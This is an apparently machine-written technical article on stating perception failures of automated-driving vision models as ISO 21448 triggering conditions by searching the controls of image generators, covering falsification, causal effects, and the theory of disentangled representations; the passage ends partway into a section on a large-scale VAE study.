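# Stating perception failures as triggering conditions through the controls of image generators

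## Falsification, triggering conditions and controllable image generators

Automated cars and driver-assistance systems rely on machine-learned vision models to find pedestrians, vehicles, lane markings and signs in camera images. Engineers test these models on recorded footage and on images from a generative model, a neural network trained on a large set of photographs to produce similar new images. A program can search the generative model's inputs for failures by checking how the vision model performs on each resulting image and moving towards inputs that make its performance worse, until the vision model fails.

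Anyone who has to argue that a car is safe needs to know which real-world conditions go with a perception failure, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian in dark clothing. The failing image alone is not enough, because nobody can count, avoid or design around a situation they cannot describe. Image generators differ a lot in how much their inputs help with this description, because the inputs mean different things.

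### Falsification as optimisation

Falsification is a search for inputs on which the system under test, here the vision model, violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method for cars, aircraft and other machines whose software acts on the physical world. A tester disturbs the system's environment and looks for a counterexample, a disturbance that makes the system violate its requirement. The survey distinguishes falsification from two more demanding tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, which both require a model of how probable each disturbance is. Falsification doesn't need such a model, so it can also find failures that would almost never happen on a road.

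Random trials will find common failures, but finding rare ones calls for a score that falls as the system gets closer to breaking the requirement. Falsification then becomes an ordinary minimisation problem. For example, one requirement in the survey is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A suitable score is the margin by which a flight meets that rule, which is large when the aircraft stay well apart, small after a near miss, and negative once they have broken the rule.

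The same recipe carries over to images. Let G be the generator, c the inputs that the tester sets on purpose, z all the rest of its input, and x = G(c, z) the image that comes out. Suppose the requirement is that a detector report a nearby pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.5. A simple score s(x) is the detector's confidence for that pedestrian minus 0.5, and the task is:

find c and z that make s(G(c, z)) as small as possible, and stop when it drops below zero.

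Search programs do this in two main ways. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of generator inputs and breeds new ones from those with the best scores. It needs only the outputs of the system under test, which is why *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) treats the search as black-box optimisation. With access to the system's internals, a tester can instead compute gradients. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) takes this approach, tracing the output back through the vision model and then through the generator to find which generator inputs would lower the score fastest.

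The score also depends on knowing the correct label. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, define a failure as a disagreement between the system under test and an oracle, which is whatever supplies the true label. No annotator has labelled a newly generated image, so testers often take the label from the generator's controls. For example, a tester who asked for a pedestrian on the left assumes that the image shows one there. If the generator drew a lamp post instead, a detector that reports no pedestrian is correct, and the image is not a valid counterexample.

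### ISO 21448 and the triggering condition

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system as designed is not good enough for the situation. It applies to systems from emergency braking up to full driving automation. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO currently lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

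ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either a gap in the specification (nobody wrote down what the system should do with an uncommon road sign) or a limit on technical performance (a sensor with too short a range) that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers reactions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, certain foreseeable misuse by the driver. In the standard, a condition remains a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can start such a reaction.

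ISO illustrates this with an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is, for instance, the low accuracy of the system's perception. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, which ISO does not specify. In a real case, identifying that circumstance takes most of the effort. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does this for a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system did not recognise a tractor-trailer. The paper identifies the triggering source as a white trailer against a brightly lit sky. This disturbed the recognition software's extraction of features from the image, so the software missed the trailer.

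The triggering condition in that statement includes both the trailer and the sky. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions, which for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

A search over still images can address only part of what the standard covers. When a detector misses a pedestrian, ISO calls this an output insufficiency of one element. It may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle by itself or only together with errors elsewhere, for example in the radar, and testing the detector alone cannot show which. ISO also distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which runs over time. A generated photograph can show light, weather and clothing, but not a sequence of events like the one in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies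 and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), where a car brakes too late for a slower vehicle ahead on a curve because its cruise-control radar has too narrow a field of view for bends.

Engineers usually draw up triggering conditions from the top down, dividing broad categories into finer ones. The database behind *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), for example, goes from environmental conditions to weather, then to snow, then to heavy snow. Xing and colleagues used a similar structured vocabulary to derive 87 conditions for one automated vehicle, tested 20 of them in the field, and saw risky behaviour under eight. Every condition on such a list is put into words before anyone tests it, whereas a search through an image generator finds the failure first, and the description, if any, comes afterwards.

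### How the generators work

The notation x = G(c, z) covers quite different kinds of generators. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-made images, uses almost the same notation for its generator, a function of a noise vector and a conditioning input such as a text prompt. The tester sets the control c. The residual noise z, usually a list of random numbers, determines everything c doesn't specify. If c is "a pedestrian at night", z determines the face, the coat, the street and the parked cars. Keeping both fixed reproduces the image, while keeping c and redrawing z gives a new image that should still fit the description.

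A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, and its outputs provide the generator's training signal. After training, only the generator is useful to a tester. Its possible input vectors make up its latent space, also called its code space. Nearby vectors generally give similar images, so a search can proceed in small steps.

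Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Weissl and colleagues describe training as adding random noise to real images in many steps until almost only noise remains, while a network learns to predict the noise (or the clean image) at each step. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the network to reverse this process step by step. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed code of the image, which saves computation, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels. The starting noise serves as z. The control can be a text prompt that influences every denoising step, or a map or pose that enters through an added network such as ControlNet.

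StyleGAN is a family of GANs that many testers favour because it offers more than one place to intervene. Its second version, StyleGAN2, has three code spaces, which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared:

- Z is where generation starts. The program draws 512 random numbers, typically from a normal distribution.
- W is an intermediate space. A small network, the mapping network, converts the 512 numbers from Z into 512 others.
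- StyleSpace, or S, holds the style values. At each layer of the generator, a learned linear map plus a constant turns the W code into one number per channel, and that number scales how strongly the channel acts on the image. A generator for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 of them.

Early layers mostly affect overall shape and pose, while later ones mostly affect texture and lighting. Changes tend to be more local the further along this chain a tester makes them. One number in W affects the style values of whole layers, whereas one number in StyleSpace acts on a single channel.

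Wu and colleagues measured the difference on 500,000 generated portraits. They ran 40 classifiers over the portraits for attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, and kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough. They then scored each space on disentanglement, the degree to which each of its dimensions captures at most one attribute. On a scale up to 1, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. These results are for faces, with attributes that people had chosen and labelled in advance, and a generator of street scenes could score higher or lower.

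A basic StyleGAN has no control c because its whole input is random, so the tester has to make one. A common way is to pick a starting code w and a direction d, then generate images from w + a·d for different values of a. The number a is then the control, and w is part of the residual variation.

Choosing between GANs and diffusion models involves a trade-off. Chen and colleagues used StyleGAN for their tests because diffusion models take a lot of computation to run and their codes are not disentangled. In the same year, Weissl and colleagues, who include two members of the first team, chose diffusion models because GANs have too little capacity for complex, high-fidelity images. Street scenes are complex, so the generators with the most disentangled codes probably don't produce the best images of traffic.

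### Five kinds of control

Testers have used, or could use, several sorts of input as c:

- Latent directions, where the tester sets how far to move along a line in the code space. The line has no name until somebody looks at the images and gives it one.
- Attributes in words, such as "heavy rain" or "dark coat".
- Segmentation layouts, maps that assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person and so fix where things are and what outline they have.
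- Depth maps, which give the distance from the camera at every pixel.
- Body pose, usually a skeleton of joint positions for each person in the picture.

The controls of image generators differ in how much of the picture they specify and in how easily a person could find the same setting on a street. "Heavy rain" is easy to look for. A depth map is precise, but it consists of perhaps a million numbers, and no one would recognise it from a car.

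### A point and a condition

A successful search returns a single pair (c, z) whose image makes the system fail. The pair is a good test case, since anyone with the same generator can reproduce the image and check whether a repaired detector handles it correctly. But a safety analysis requires a condition, which covers many situations, most of which no one has generated or photographed.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), which tests a navigation system in a simulator, counts a scenario file as a triggering condition if running it leads the system to violate a safety constraint. This definition makes triggering conditions easy to record, but it fits poorly with the wording of ISO 21448, where a triggering condition is a condition *of* a scenario. The file contains the whole scenario, including walls and obstacles that had nothing to do with the failure.

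In *Workflows for safety engineers*, ASAM, the body behind the OpenSCENARIO format for driving simulations, recommends that engineers log a failing run, recover the underlying scenario with its parameters left open, and vary the parameters to find out which ones matter. Engineers add triggering conditions to the safety analysis only after this, with an estimate of how often the conditions occur. In a companion workflow, they remove accidental detail, for example by considering whether a truck or a motorcycle could have caused the same outcome as a car that cut in and braked hard.

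A search can also look for a description of failures from the start. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, identifies the lack of any high-level description of failures as a weakness of black-box sampling. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already tried to address this with a program that searches over logical expressions about what other road users do and when. It looks for an expression such that any behaviour fitting it makes the automated car crash. In a simulated left turn across traffic, behaviour drawn from the best expressions caused at least ten times as many failures as behaviour from the comparison method, which sampled the possible disturbances uniformly.

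That worked with disturbances named before the search began, such as the oncoming car braking moderately, speeding up or switching its turn signal. Much of an image generator's input is z, a set of hundreds or many more random numbers, none of which individually represents a condition such as "low sun". The search can still change z, and if it drives the score below zero mainly by doing so, the tester has a failing image but can say very little about it. Searching over c instead helps only to the extent that its settings correspond to something in the world and change the image as their names suggest.

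## What a stated triggering condition requires of a search parameter

Suppose a tester finds that a pedestrian detector fails whenever one of the generator's inputs goes above 2.3. To use this in a safety analysis, an engineer has to know what 2.3 looks like on a street, and whether it is the cause of the failures or only accompanies them. A search parameter can supply a triggering condition only if it passes five tests:

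- The setting has a description outside the generator.
- The generated image realises the setting.
- Nothing else in the image changes with the setting.
- Failures recur when the tester redraws the residual noise.
- People can recognise the condition in real scenes.

### A description outside the generator

Driving simulators are the easiest case because their programmers have named each parameter, such as hour, weather, car model or distance. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, used such parameters to describe the failures of SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars. They wrote four traffic scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing ranges of possible scenes, and rendered them with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each scenario they generated 950 images to learn from and 950 to check against.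 An image counted as a failure if SqueezeDet missed too many cars or reported too many that were not there. They used standard rule-learning programs to look for combinations of parameter values that went with failure, then wrote the best rules back into the Scenic program and generated 500 new images to fit each one.

In one scenario, a car sticks out from a traffic island. SqueezeDet failed on 34.7% of the original images and on 87.2% of the new images that fitted this rule: x coordinate at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 metres, car model "Pranger". The distance means the same thing on any road, but the x coordinate is a position on the game's map, and the Pranger is one of the game's vehicles. In a similar rule for correct detections, Kim and colleagues could translate the x coordinate into a distance of more than 11 metres to the other car, but only because the camera always stood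 in the same place.

A parameter can also have an everyday name that doesn't describe the triggering condition. In another scenario, three cars merge into the lane at a spot the team chose because the sun rises straight ahead and causes glare. The failure rule includes "hour at most 8.00". The hour probably stands for the glare, in which case "before eight in the morning" would be wrong for any street that runs in another direction.

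Many inputs of an image generator have no name. The idea of sorting visual properties by whether people can name them goes back to Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*. They wanted properties that help a computer tell categories of images apart and also mean something to people. Their program divided images into two groups by a plane in a space of measured image features, then lined up sample images by their position relative to the plane. For each line-up, twenty people said what changed from left to right and rated how obvious the change was from 1 to 4. A property with an average rating above 3 counted as nameable. Some divisions separated the categories well but didn't pass, such as one with elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. A detector could easily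 do worse on one side of a division like this, and nobody would be able to state the triggering condition.

### An image that realises the setting

A simulator can accept a setting that has no effect. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023), a talk from the German Aerospace Center, reports 900 runs in the CARLA driving simulator in which a cyclist ignores an automated car's right of way at a junction. Going from low to high precipitation changed the braking the car needed by only 0.03 metres per second squared because CARLA did not implement precipitation, so the result does not show that rain has little effect on braking.

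An image generator that ignores the words "heavy rain" in a prompt would give the same false reassurance. The tester therefore has to check that the image shows heavy rain, and can't use the system under test to do so, because its perception is in question.

Some triggering conditions cannot appear in an image. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a case where an automated car cannot predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in an occluded area. The car's camera image is the same whether or not a fully hidden pedestrian is there, so no control of an image generator can express the difference.

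### Nothing else changes with the setting

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up probabilities to show how a second factor can reverse a conclusion. In its model, the weather affects both how bright objects look and how often a camera-based detector misses them. Bright objects occur mostly in sunshine, when detection is easy. The miss rate is 4.76% for bright objects and 5.5% for all objects, so brightness seems to help. But making every object bright without changing the weather raises the miss rate to 5.85%.

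Judea Pearl's theory of causation has a notation for these two quantities:

P(miss | brightness = high) = 4.76%

P(miss | do(brightness = high)) = 5.85%

The first number describes cases in which brightness happened to be high, while the second describes what happens when brightness is set to high and everything it doesn't affect stays the same. An engineer who mistook the first for the second might add a step that brightens the camera image, which in the model raises the overall miss rate to 5.66%. A step that moves images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

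A tester who turns a control wants the second kind of number, but generators are trained on photographs, in which certain features tend to appear together. A control labelled "night" may also turn on headlights and remove pedestrians, so a detector may fail on the resulting image because of the headlights. Statistical adjustment can partly correct for these extra changes, provided the tester has noticed and measured them.

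### Failures that recur

One failing image shows only that the system fails for one draw of the residual noise z. To find out whether the setting c matters, the tester holds c fixed, redraws z many times and counts the failures. The failure rate has to be clearly higher than the rate without the setting, but it needn't be close to 100%.

The images in this count must also be new. In the fourth scenario of Kim and colleagues, a car suddenly cuts into the lane, and SqueezeDet failed on 10.4% of the original images. One of their rule learners produced a failure rule, but SqueezeDet failed on only 9.9% of the 500 new images they generated to fit it. The rule described some of the failures it was learned from but did not predict new ones. A different learner's rule for the same scenario raised the failure rate to 57.3%.

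Even a simulator has residual variation. The game sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera although the Scenic program contained none, and SqueezeDet often took them for cars. Kim and colleagues could neither remove these pedestrians nor get data on them from the game. They suspect this is why one of their rule learners did poorly in the affected scenario.

### Recognition in real scenes

The rule that reached 57.3% lists three of the game's car models and several ranges of paint colour. One car must have a red value above 178 and no higher than 224. Real cars have paint colours too, but an annotator can't read such a value off a photograph, because the light changes the colour the camera records. Nobody could use this rule to collect matching footage or estimate how often the situation occurs.

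A condition stated in plain words can have a milder form of the same problem. For the 50 most obvious properties in Parikh and Grauman's study, about 12 of the 20 people gave the same word. For the 50 subtlest, about six did. That was enough agreement for Parikh and Grauman, who only needed each property to mean something to the person naming it. Safety engineers need more, because two people who search the same recordings for the same condition should find the same scenes. For stating triggering conditions, a nameable control is therefore one whose setting people can describe in words, recognise in images and look for in the world.

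Recognition matters because evidence from generated images eventually has to be checked against evidence from the road, and there may not be much of that. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They limited the share of wrong detections by discarding uncertain ones, and tested whether a cut-off chosen in one condition still kept to the limit in another. When they counted single frames, it sometimes did not, for instance after a move from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. But frames from one drive resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. When they counted separate recordings instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two widely used collections of driving data, was large enough to show that any limit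 was met, even though rain is about as easy to recognise as a condition can be. A generator can supply any number of independent draws of z, but these only show how the detector handles rain as the generator renders it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester generates 1,000 images of a pedestrian crossing a street and labels each one for low sun and for dark clothing. The detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of them.

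| Condition | Images | Failures | Failure rate | Lift | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Low sun | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 5.0 | 50% |
| Dark clothing | 240 | 34 | 14.2% | 2.4 | 57% |
| Low sun with dark clothing | 40 | 26 | 65.0% | 10.8 | 43% |
| Low sun without dark clothing | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Dark clothing without low sun | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.7 | 13% |
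| Neither | 700 | 22 | 3.1% | 0.5 | 37% |

Lift is the failure rate under a condition divided by the overall failure rate, which is 6% here. The last column gives the share of the 60 failures that the condition covers.

The condition to write down is the conjunction of low sun *and* dark clothing. Low-sun images have a failure rate of 30% and account for half of all failures, but in 26 of those 30 failures the pedestrian also wears dark clothing. The failure rate is 6.7% for low sun without dark clothing, 4% for dark clothing without low sun, and 3.1% for images with neither. The difference between 6.7% and 3.1% rests on four failures and could be chance. If each feature simply added its own small effect, the 40 images with both would have a failure rate of about 7.5%, or three failures, rather than the 26 observed.

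The 30% failure rate for low sun also depends on how many of the low-sun images show dark clothing, which is 40% here. If only 10% did, the same detector would fail on 12.5% of low-sun images. The 65% failure rate for low sun and dark clothing together would not change.

Conditions can combine in other ways. Gansch and colleagues calculate joint effects for a car that merges the results of two sensors, again with illustrative numbers. Heavy occlusion makes a miss 3.95 times as likely, dense traffic 8.13 times, and both together 32.1 times, which is the product of the separate effects. This is expected when each condition mainly disturbs a different sensor and the car usually misses an object only if both sensors do. In the pedestrian example, low sun multiplies the failure rate by 2.1 and dark clothing by 1.3, but the two together multiply it by almost 21, far more than the 2.7 obtained by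 multiplying their separate effects.

Because the conjunction is so specific, it covers only 43% of the failures. "Low sun or dark clothing" would cover 63%, but only 12.7% of the 300 images it includes are failures. The 22 failures with neither feature need one or more other explanations.

The tester has to draw the 1,000 images at random. A falsification search moves towards failures, so a failure rate calculated from the images it passes through mostly reflects the path of the search. Forty images is also a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval around the 65% runs from about 50% to 78%. If the tester had labelled 20 features instead of two, there would be 190 pairs, some of which would stand out by chance. To address both problems, the tester can generate a few hundred new images with low sun and dark clothing and count again, which takes little effort with a generator. These counts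 don't measure how often the combination occurs in traffic, since its 4% share of the images only reflects how often the tester's generator produced it.

### Adversarial images, error clusters and counterfactual explanations

An adversarial image, found by a search that pushes the system towards an error, is a single point and should not be mistaken for a triggering condition. Its failure may depend on details of z that disappear with the next draw. The scenario files in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* use symbolic coordinates, which are easier to interpret than pixels, but one failing file is still a single point.

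A cluster of errors is a group of failing images that resemble each other by some measure. Like Parikh and Grauman's divisions, the group may have no name. It also leaves out the images on which the system did well, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. In the worked example, someone who sorted only the 60 failures would find dark clothing in 34 of them and low sun in 30, and might conclude that clothing is the bigger problem. They would also find a large group of 22 failures in ordinary conditions, which is large mainly because 700 of the images were ordinary.

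A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different in one image for the result to change. Gansch and colleagues place such questions on Pearl's three-step ladder. The lowest step, association, covers questions such as what the failing images have in common. The second, intervention, covers how the failure rate changes when someone sets a factor. The highest, the counterfactual, covers whether the detector would have seen a particular pedestrian if her coat had been white.

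A triggering condition belongs on the middle step because it concerns a factor's effect across many scenes. For one of the 26 failures in the example, it may be true both that the pedestrian would have been detected in a white coat and that she would have been detected with the sun higher. Each counterfactual covers only half of the condition, and neither shows how many other pedestrians it applies to. A matched pair (two generated images meant to differ in only one control) tests the white-coat counterfactual for one draw of z. A few hundred such pairs with different draws give an estimate of the coat's general effect, as long as only the coat changes.

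### How safety engineers identify triggering conditions

The 87 conditions that Xing and colleagues derived for their automated vehicle, a road sweeper, came from two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of concepts, their properties and their relations. One ontology covers triggering sources in the environment:

- things that the vehicle has to deal with, such as pedestrians and obstacles
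- things that merely get in the way, such as leaves and litter
- changes to the whole surroundings, such as rain and light

The other ontology divides perception into sensing and recognition. In sensing, a camera receives light or a lidar receives its own reflected laser pulses. In recognition, software extracts features and classifies objects.

A complete triggering condition in this scheme states a source, the stage of perception it disturbs, and the effect. To generate candidates, the engineers take each property of a source, assume its worst plausible value (for example, a surface that reflects almost nothing), and judge how much this would harm each stage. They then grade the candidates by probability and by how critical the resulting perception failure would be. Relations such as "occluded by" or "similar to" join sources into conjunctions.

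One condition on their list, strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall, is close to the invented example. In the field test, the sweeper's camera did not recognise the pedestrian. The lidar detected a stationary obstacle, and the vehicle tried to steer around the person instead of stopping to wait. A pedestrian with legs hidden behind traffic barrels led to the same kind of risky behaviour. When the pedestrian also wore clothes in the colour of the barrels, which should have made things worse, the vehicle only hesitated. One test case per condition is too few to tell whether the clothes made a difference or the two runs differed in some other respect.

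Conditions from an ontology come with a description, and people can usually recognise them, but the conditions lack numbers. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that every listed condition is valid, and that someone still has to work out measurable values for terms like "strong sunlight".

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, look for conditions that the experts forgot. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from influences to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Two experts drew the network for a lidar detector, with arrows from factors such as occlusion and reflection to missed objects. The team filled in the probabilities from 80% of a set of recordings, mostly from European highways, and kept 20% for testing. The procedure then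 goes through these steps:

1. For each object in the test data, compute a p-value, the share of training examples whose outcome was at least as improbable according to the network.
2. Flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values of 5% or less. The network explains such a scene badly.
3. Have the experts look at the flagged scenes and suggest what is missing.
4. Add the suggestion to the network, learn the probabilities again, and see whether the number of flagged scenes goes down.

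For missed objects, the experts had suggestions for 33 of the flagged scenes and none for another 29. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, and they accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) raised the number by 29%, so they rejected it. Adding the driving context (highway or urban) reduced the number by 4%, which they called inconclusive because the data had 199,645 points from highways and 863 from cities.

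A search through an image generator follows the same order and has the same weaknesses. The experts noticed cars loaded on a trailer in some flagged scenes but could not test this factor because the recordings had no labels for it. A drop in flagged scenes shows that a factor helps predict misses, but not that it causes them. Adee and colleagues concede that a third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density.

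In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), from the German Aerospace Center and its partners, have analysts draw a causal graph of what they believe influences what. The analysts check the graph against data and use it to compute the effects of interventions, written do(...). In the main example, low friction between tyre and road, the graph has to show how low friction arises, for instance from rain and frost, and how much it raises the danger. Analysts can then look for a factor worth acting on. For instance, they could consider barring the vehicle from driving in heavy precipitation at or below 0 °C, and use the same graph to calculate whether this rule would reduce the danger enough.

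Neurohr applies the method to the CARLA junction, with a car that sees through a front camera. The measure of danger is the braking the car needs to avoid the cyclist. An object blocking the view raised the required braking by 2.01 metres per second squared, or 82%, and low instead of high local illumination raised it by 0.85, or 28%. These are average effects on a whole vehicle's behaviour, which is closer to what ISO 21448 is about than a detector's score on a still image. They are also simulated, and Neurohr requires the simulation to be valid for the situation under study. The simulation met that requirement poorly for rain, but the missing effect was easy to trace because someone could find out what CARLA implements.

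## Disentanglement and the limits of learning it from images

In a driving simulator, programmers decide what each parameter changes. An image generator's inputs get their effects from training on photographs, and this training does not guarantee that one input will control the sun and another the fog. Disentanglement means that each input changes only one factor of the scene. The main theoretical question is whether a model can learn it from images alone, without labels for the factors.

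### An example with sun and fog

Imagine a generator with two codes. The first, z1, sets the height of the sun, and the second, z2, sets the density of the fog. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new codes:

u = (z1 + z2)/√2

v = (z1 − z2)/√2

The coordinates u and v describe the same points as z1 and z2, but with the axes turned by 45 degrees and one of them flipped. Because the cloud of points (z1, z2) is round, u and v are also independent standard normals. A second generator could take u and v, compute z1 and z2 from them, and then draw the scene. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, but increasing u would both raise the sun and thicken the fog.

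Suppose a detector fails whenever z1 is greater than 2, regardless of the fog. This happens in about 2.3% of images. In the second generator, the failure region is u + v > 2√2, which depends on both codes. A tester who looks only at u will find that the detector fails on about 33% of images with u above 2. Those images tend to show a high sun and thick fog, so the tester may report this combination as the triggering condition, although the fog has no effect. The failure rate is also 33% for v above 2, where the images tend to show a high sun and clear air.

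### What counts as disentangled

Researchers have defined disentanglement in several ways, and u and v meet two of these four definitions.

| Definition | Requirement | Do u and v meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent codes | The codes are statistically independent | Yes |
| One code per factor | A change in one factor of the scene changes one code | No |
| Symmetry-based | Each kind of change in the world acts on its own part of the code space | Yes |
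| Interventional | Setting one code changes one factor and leaves the others as they were | No |

Statistical independence describes how the codes are distributed, not how they affect the image. StyleGAN's 512 input numbers are independent by construction, yet they formed the least disentangled of the three spaces in the StyleSpace study. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual intuition of disentanglement as one code per factor.

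Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement in terms of the changes that are possible in the world. In their example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour. Together these changes form a mathematical group, which splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled if it splits into three matching parts, each of which responds to one subgroup and stays fixed under the other two. The parts need not line up with individual codes. The codes u and v therefore meet this definition, because changes in the sun move a point along one diagonal of the (u, v) plane and changes in the fog move it along the other.

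Under this definition, some factors cannot be disentangled. For example, rotations in three dimensions do not split into three separate subgroups, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. However, the definition takes the split as given. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may also split in ways that mix position with colour, and they leave finding a natural split to future work.

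*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives the interventional definition of disentanglement, under which factors may be correlated because they share a cause, but setting one must not change another. For example, if a workshop's 3D printers can print certain shapes only in certain colours, an object's shape helps predict its colour, but repainting the object does not change its shape.

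A triggering condition needs the interventional definition, applied to the generator, because a tester sets a control and then looks at the image. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide it into two requirements. Let e_sun(x) be the true height of the sun in image x and e_rest(x) everything else about the scene. For a control c and residual noise z:

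- Consistency: e_sun(G(c, z)) = e_sun(G(c, z′)). Redrawing the noise does not move the sun.
- Restrictiveness: e_rest(G(c, z)) = e_rest(G(c′, z)). Changing the control changes nothing except the sun.

Neither requirement implies the other. The two requirements match two of the five tests for a search parameter, that the image realises the setting and that nothing else changes with it. Both can be applied to correlated factors, because Shu and colleagues redraw each input from the values that can occur alongside the others, so neither covers combinations that the model never draws.

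### The impossibility theorem

The sun-and-fog problem is general. Locatello and colleagues consider two or more independent codes, each with any distribution that has a density. They prove that infinitely many one-to-one functions f turn the codes into new ones with exactly the same joint distribution, in such a way that every new code depends on every old one almost everywhere. The proof constructs f in four steps:

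1. Replace each code by its percentile. This gives independent codes spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each of these into a standard normal.
3. Multiply the list of codes by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Such a matrix turns or reflects the space without stretching it, so the results are still independent standard normals, but each one now mixes all the old codes.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which brings back the original distributions.

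The codes in the sun-and-fog example are already normal, so it needs only the third step.

Suppose a learning method is given only images and finds codes that match the sun and the fog. The same photographs, with the same probabilities, could also have come from true factors f(z). The method would then return the same codes, but they would be entangled. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this problem remains even with infinitely many images.

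An inductive bias can help, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The theorem implies that a method needs assumptions about the model, so that it produces a single solution, and about the data, so that this solution is the true one.

### A disentanglement score, step by step

To score a model, someone has to know the true factors in a set of images. A widely used set of scores, DCI, comes from Eastwood and Williams and stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compute it roughly as follows:

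1. Take 10,000 images with known factors and compute the model's codes for each one.
2. For each factor, train a program to predict it from the codes, and record how much each code contributes to the prediction. This gives a table of importance values with a row for each factor and a column for each code.
3. For disentanglement, convert each column into shares that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, which is 0 if one factor has the whole share and 1 if all factors have equal shares. The code's score is 1 minus the entropy. Average over the codes, giving more weight to the more important ones.
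4. For completeness, do the same with the rows. The score is high if a single code carries most of the information about each factor.
5. For informativeness, measure the prediction error on 5,000 other images.

In the example, z1 and z2 score 1 for disentanglement and completeness, while u and v score 0 because each matters equally for sun and fog. Informativeness is in principle the same for both pairs, since u and v together determine both factors exactly. A code with 90% of its importance on the sun and 10% on the fog scores 0.53 for disentanglement. If the data had six factors instead of two, the same code would score 0.82, because its entropy is measured relative to that of an even spread over all six. Scores from different data sets are therefore hard to compare.

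Low completeness is a minor problem for a tester. If two codes affect the sun and nothing else, the tester can set both. Low disentanglement is more serious because the codes for the sun also change other things.

Different scores can also rank the same models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, that look about equally disentangled. The first scores lower than the second on DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94) but higher on the mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), which measures how much more information the most informative code carries about each factor than the next one does.

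### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how learning without labels works in practice. They compared six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network compresses an image into codes and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty pulls the codes towards independent normal distributions. Every model had ten codes and the same architecture. They ran each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets of simple images, such as geometric shapes, toys and car models, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The seeds determine the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights.

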